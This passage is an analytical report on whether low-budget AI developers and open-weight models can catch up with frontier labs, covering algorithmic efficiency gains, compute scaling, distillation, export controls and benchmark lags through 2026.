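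The formula for task length is a simplification. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) presented it in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and also tested its assumptions. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as they received one word after another. Most models got the first step right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that answered without written reasoning, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Models made errors more often when they could see their earlier mistakes, and larger models were no less prone to this. Models that reasoned before answering avoided this problem.

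So a constant error rate is too optimistic for some models, while an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes could do better than the formula predicts. But larger models did last longer, even on a task where nearly all of them began with near-perfect accuracy. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) also found that task length rises roughly as a power of training compute within two families of models, though with some levelling off at the highest levels of compute. Both results support the view that developers with big budgets keep their lead in task length.

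### What could delay or prevent convergence

The small developer catches up only because it benefits from everyone else's progress. Fogelson and colleagues point out that any steady rate of shared progress is enough for convergence on a bounded measure, even if leaders keep many of their methods secret. But the rate determines whether convergence happens within the lifetimes of people alive today. If the small developer in the loss example got better chips but none of the better algorithms, its avoidable loss would halve every 13 years instead of every 3.3, and the gap would take about 85 years to fall to 0.01 instead of 21.

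Slower progress in chips matters much less. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario analysis, assumes that expensive memory will limit improvements in hardware cost to 10–25% a year. With algorithmic progress unchanged, this would lengthen the halving time only to about four years. Gundlach and colleagues' argument therefore depends mainly on whether algorithms spread. Gains that save more compute in large training runs than in small ones would also slow small developers down.

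Shared progress may also depend on the leaders' spending, which Gundlach and colleagues treat as separate. Whitfill and colleagues assume that researchers find new algorithms through experiments, and that the compute available for those experiments limits how fast they find them. In their model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Under OpenAI's projections of its spending, an AI system that completes month-long tasks with a 50% success rate arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. If this is right, slower growth in the leaders' compute would leave small developers with fewer new methods to adopt. This would not follow if AI systems could find better algorithms without needing many more experiments.

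Gundlach and colleagues are unsure that their formula will hold for newer ways of training. The floor of 1.7 exists because the model predicts a fixed body of human text. A model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, can acquire skills that are not in the text, and training on data generated by other models also changes what there is to learn. The recent acceleration in OpenAI's loss is another reason not to extend a curve fitted to older models twenty years ahead. The theorem about bounded measures does not depend on this curve, but it can't be used to date convergence without one.

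Finally, a narrowing performance gap does not help the small developer in a winner-take-all market. For example, if a government always gives its contracts to the developer with the best model, the large developer can keep winning all of them even as the gap shrinks each year.

### Export controls, investment and dangerous capabilities

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips partly to limit what Chinese developers can train. In 2026 it loosened these controls in one respect and tightened them in another. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents. In November it closed a gap in the controls by requiring a licence for advanced chips that a data centre anywhere will use to provide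 significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule's stated aim is to undermine such companies' ability to train advanced models on US chips, as quoted in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that restricting compute may not stop frontier capabilities from becoming widespread. Fogelson and colleagues limit this conclusion to bounded measures, on which compute controls only delay a rival. At the shared rates above, a developer held to a tenth of the compute it would otherwise have falls 1.7 years behind. If the controls also deny it all improvements in chips, it needs 2.2 years of algorithmic progress to make up the loss. A delay may still be useful, for instance if the country imposing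 the controls uses it to prepare defences. If the relevant measure is unbounded, such as task length, the same controls can preserve a lasting lead.

The case for investing in ever larger models depends on the same distinction. If customers need only a fixed standard of work, cheaper models will eventually meet it and the leader's early profits will disappear. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry* describes such a market in 2030, where frontier training runs cost $18 billion to $38 billion but matching an earlier model that is still adequate costs about $5 million, because developers can build on open-weight models. The leaders can then charge high prices only for the minority of tasks that need their best models. Sinha and colleagues are more optimistic about large investments. People are often paid for their time, so an agent that completes longer tasks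 may be worth correspondingly more. Fogelson and colleagues argue that if revenue stops keeping pace with spending, the leaders will have to slow down and the gap in compute may shrink.

As in the 2023 model, developers with small budgets should eventually be able to build AI that poses dangers requiring only a fixed level of capability, such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. But the later the frontier reaches a capability, the longer these developers take to match it. A fixed-budget developer progressing at 55% of the frontier's speed is 1.6 years behind on a capability the frontier reached in year two, and about eight years behind on one it reached in year ten. Gundlach and colleagues call the period when the few leading developers have a large advantage a "governance window", much like Heim and Pilz's critical period, and warn that they could use it to accumulate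 power.

In practice the window can be much shorter, because some well-funded developers release their models' weights. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the level that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on an index of hacking ability.

But whether a hack succeeds also depends on the target's defences. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two newer models could break into a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted weakness. Cheaper models should eventually be able to break into the weaker network too, because its defences are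 fixed. But if a network's owners keep improving its security, an attacker with an older model may never catch up with them.

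## Who has gained from efficiency so far

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson) assumes that new algorithms help small developers as much as they help the leaders. Later experiments suggest otherwise. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), including Lynch and Thompson, found that the most important improvements of the past decade saved far more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

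### Savings that grow with scale

By an earlier estimate, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance in language modelling by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues investigated which inventions were responsible by removing refinements one at a time from a small Transformer, the design behind current language models, and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most refinements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

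Transformers showed larger savings over LSTMs, the older design they replaced after 2017. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reduce its avoidable loss to 3.4, and 29 times as much to reduce it to 2.5. The better the result a developer wanted, the more the Transformer saved. Later refinements to the Transformer, by contrast, saved a similar factor at every size, because a Transformer without them improved with compute at almost the same rate as a modern one.

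Developers also learned to divide their compute better between model size and training data. Following an influential rule from 2020, they had put too much of their growing compute budgets into larger models and too little into more data. A correction in 2022 made little difference to small training runs but more to large ones.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these savings to a large 2023 training run of about 1.3 × 10²² operations. They compared the savings on a logarithmic scale because the savings multiply.

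| Change | Compute saved at a 2023 budget | Share of the total, in logarithms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Better division between model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Refinements that save the same factor at any scale | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The two scale-dependent gains make up 88% of the total. For a run of 10¹⁶ operations, the total saving might be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold saving that a decade of steadily improving chips would provide.

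This would slow small developers considerably. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises the gains from algorithms as 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier. Suppose the developer with the fixed $1,000 budget gained 1.5 times a year from algorithms instead of 2.8, and still 1.4 times a year from better chips. Its effective compute would then grow by a factor of 2.1 a year instead of 3.92, and its avoidable loss would halve about every six years instead of every 3.3.

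Even the slower rate may be too high, because it depends on the comparison with LSTMs. A series of ever larger Transformers seems to gain 63% in efficiency every year when measured against an LSTM, even if nobody invents anything new. The same series stays about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, with no yearly gain. A small developer who already uses Transformers benefits only from progress beyond them.

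However, this extrapolation is long. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 budget is more than a million times the 10¹⁶ operations at which the fitted curves begin. A modest error in the slope for LSTMs would greatly change the figure of 352. Researchers have also spent years learning to train large Transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the difference. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) offers some support from experiments with two sizes of small model. Techniques that the team expected to work best at scale made the smaller model worse and roughly broke even in the larger one. The experiments did not include models large enough to show a clear benefit.

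The LSTM experiments also left out improvements in data. The twelvefold saving that Patel and Han attributed to better public datasets came from fairly small training runs, so small developers have probably gained more overall than the comparison of designs suggests.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that progress has favoured large runs but suggest this might change. Labs were increasing their compute quickly, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that suited large runs, and the means to test them. If compute stopped growing, researchers might find better ways to use small runs, as some academic groups already do. Nobody has tested this on a large scale, and small developers would benefit only if someone did the research and published it.

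Such research can be inexpensive. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 techniques used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. About half could have been developed with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, or with only eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. The experiments that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than half of what $1,000 buys in the two-developer example.

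But these figures cover only the experiments in the original publications, leaving out failures, secret work and later tests at larger scale. Among techniques that needed significant compute, the amount required grew by a factor of 2.53 a year, faster than chips became cheaper. A lab with little compute may also discard a good idea because it looks useless in a small model. Outsiders can therefore invent important algorithms, but the leaders are better placed to recognise which ones work at scale, and they gain the most from them.

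### Bigger frontier models, cheaper modest ones

Released models show both the access effect and the performance effect. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It used a regression to divide each model's MMLU-Pro score into the contributions of training compute, progress common to all developers, the developer's own lasting advantage, and factors specific to the model.

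The table applies this to two comparisons. The first is between the best models early and late in the period, and the second is between the smallest models from major developers that scored at least 15%. The contributions are in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, corrected for guessing.

| | Best model | Smallest model scoring at least 15% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier model | Llama 2 70B, 30.2% | Flan-UL2, 16.6% |
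| Later model | GPT-4.5, 84.6% | Minitron 4B, 18.0% |
| Training compute | rose about 5,000-fold | fell about 50-fold |
| Contribution of compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Contribution of common progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Contribution of the developer's advantage | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Contribution of the particular model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The 50-fold fall is the access effect. Mertens and colleagues mention a fall of nearly 8,000-fold when they include small developers, but do not publish the details of that calculation. The performance effect is the leaders' gain from the same common progress, which was equivalent to having 7.5 times more compute. The compute the leaders actually used grew far more, by 5,000-fold. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, so the leaders moved ahead mainly by using more of it.

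Common progress contributes the same +0.7 in both columns because the regression assumes that it multiplies everyone's compute equally. If newer algorithms had favoured large runs during these years, the effect of compute on scores should have grown over time. Mertens and colleagues found no significant change of this kind. This does not contradict the LSTM experiments, since the switch to Transformers ended well before 2022.

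Developers did not share all their gains, although Pilz, Heim and Brown had assumed for simplicity that they did. Microsoft's models used compute about 61 times as efficiently as those of small developers, while DeepSeek's were only 2.3 times as efficient. Even after allowing for release dates, some models from a single developer used compute more than 40 times as efficiently as others. These differences matter most below the frontier, where a company with good methods can sell a small, cheap model that a rival cannot easily match.

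Some of the models that took the least compute to train also depend on models that took much more. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and training the result to imitate the original. The 50-fold reduction in compute doesn't include the compute used to train that larger model.

Compute figures for closed models are uncertain too. Mertens and colleagues use an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations for GPT-4.5, eight times what Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, a later and very large model. If GPT-4.5 used only a tenth as much, compute would still be the main cause, contributing about 2.1 of the 2.5 points instead of 2.9. The study also leaves out models that reason at length before answering. When Mertens and colleagues added ten of them, compute remained the largest factor at the frontier but mattered somewhat less.

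### Competing with a tenth of the compute

DeepSeek-R1, one of those reasoning models, is the best-known case of a developer doing well with less compute. In January 2025 it rivalled OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether labs can regularly overcome such a difference. Many Chinese and open-weight developers would have to do so to keep up. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

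A lab with less compute could invent better methods than the leaders, copy theirs, or train on the outputs of their models (distillation). A method narrows the gap only if it helps the smaller lab more than it helps the leaders.

DeepSeek has invented methods that other labs admire, and its shortage of compute gives it a reason to take risks on ideas that save compute. But the leading labs can run more experiments, and they gain more from algorithms that work best at scale. They also pay more, with junior researchers earning around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The Transformer came from Google and the first reasoning models from OpenAI, both of which have plenty of compute. Epoch AI therefore thinks the leading labs are more likely than rivals with less compute to make the next discovery of this kind.

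Copying a method is easier than inventing it, and several labs built reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes with several times less compute. However, a lab that understands a new method still needs perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders continue to improve in the meantime. The leaders can also copy other developers, especially those who publish their work. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they need to do their own research even when they can copy.

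Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, favours smaller labs most clearly, because the leader has already paid for the stronger model. It also needs little data. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens from its R1 model to train smaller models, and Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused three Chinese labs, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of training on Claude's outputs.

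Distillation reduces compute much more on some tasks than on others. Distilling R1 into existing models took several orders of magnitude less compute on a mathematics test, but only several times less on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Smaller models also lose more of the teacher's ability. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. A lab that wants strong reasoning across many tasks must still do much of its own reinforcement learning, and a leading lab can withhold its best model. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation makes up for part of a tenfold difference in compute across a broad set of abilities, but probably not all of it.

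DeepSeek's R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 with perhaps a tenth of the compute, but OpenAI had announced o1 four months earlier. The improved R1 that DeepSeek released in May 2025 scored 142 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, while OpenAI's o3 from April scored 147. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 after about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations of training. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150 after an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵. Kimi K2.5 nearly matched the frontier of five or six months earlier with about a tenth of the compute, but by then OpenAI had released a model that scored 154.

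### The gap in 2026

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average three months, or about 7 points, behind the best closed ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In its latest ECI measurement, from May 2026, the lag was four months and 8 points. The uncertainty around a single model's score is often about ten points, so the change may mean little. Still, there is no sign that open-weight models are catching up, and the index has no maximum score at which closed models would stall and let them close the gap.

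The lag is longer for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, includes a lag of about seven months in September 2026 in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. In October, Barry found a lag of six to seven months in hacking ability, at the upper end of the four to seven months that Britain's AI Security Institute had found by August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

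Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so their progress depends partly on China's supply of chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. A comparison of two sites is weak evidence of total national capacity, and Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, though the United States has tightened its rules on this. But the gap between the two sites is slightly larger than the tenfold gap that Epoch AI already doubted efficiency could overcome.

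A lag that stays constant in months can also hide a growing gap in performance. In the record of OpenAI's loss that Cotra and Denain analysed with Cunningham, the logarithm of perplexity (a form of loss) fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. A developer four months behind OpenAI would have had a loss about 0.007 higher at the old rate, compared with about 0.05 higher at the new one. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so the record does not show whether its competitors have accelerated as well.

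Whether competitors can catch up with OpenAI depends on what caused its recent acceleration. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum post, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up one stage of training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and unused computing power at once. If so, part of the acceleration was a single jump that other labs may not need to copy. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) instead attributes much of the recent acceleration in AI research to compute efficiency rather than more compute. In that case, competitors would need to discover or copy OpenAI's methods. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that the published figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. However, competitors can't tell from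 loss figures alone how it got there.

Loss also leaves out some differences between developers. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems. Two labs' models could therefore have the same loss but quite different abilities.

These comparisons all measure open-weight models against closed models that the public can test. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Open-weight models therefore probably lag the best existing models by more than four months. Keeping a model internal also prevents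 competitors from distilling it, which removes their most promising way of catching up.

The companies can still use such models in their own research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that if each extra ECI point raised research productivity by at least 15%, progress could accelerate without more staff or compute. They estimate that each point currently raises it by about 9%. This estimate relies on Anthropic engineers' own reports, which imply that they became four times as productive while the company's models gained 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is too high, but they also expect the benefit per point to grow.

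Small labs can buy some of this help. In an experiment by METR, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but spending beyond the low thousands of dollars brought little more. If other research tasks are similar, a small lab can afford most of the help a given model can provide. It can rent any public model, but not the ones that Anthropic and OpenAI keep private. At 9% a point, a private model 8 points better than the best public one would make its owner roughly twice as productive at research as a lab using the public model. The leaders could then pull further ahead in efficiency even if the gap in compute stayed the same.
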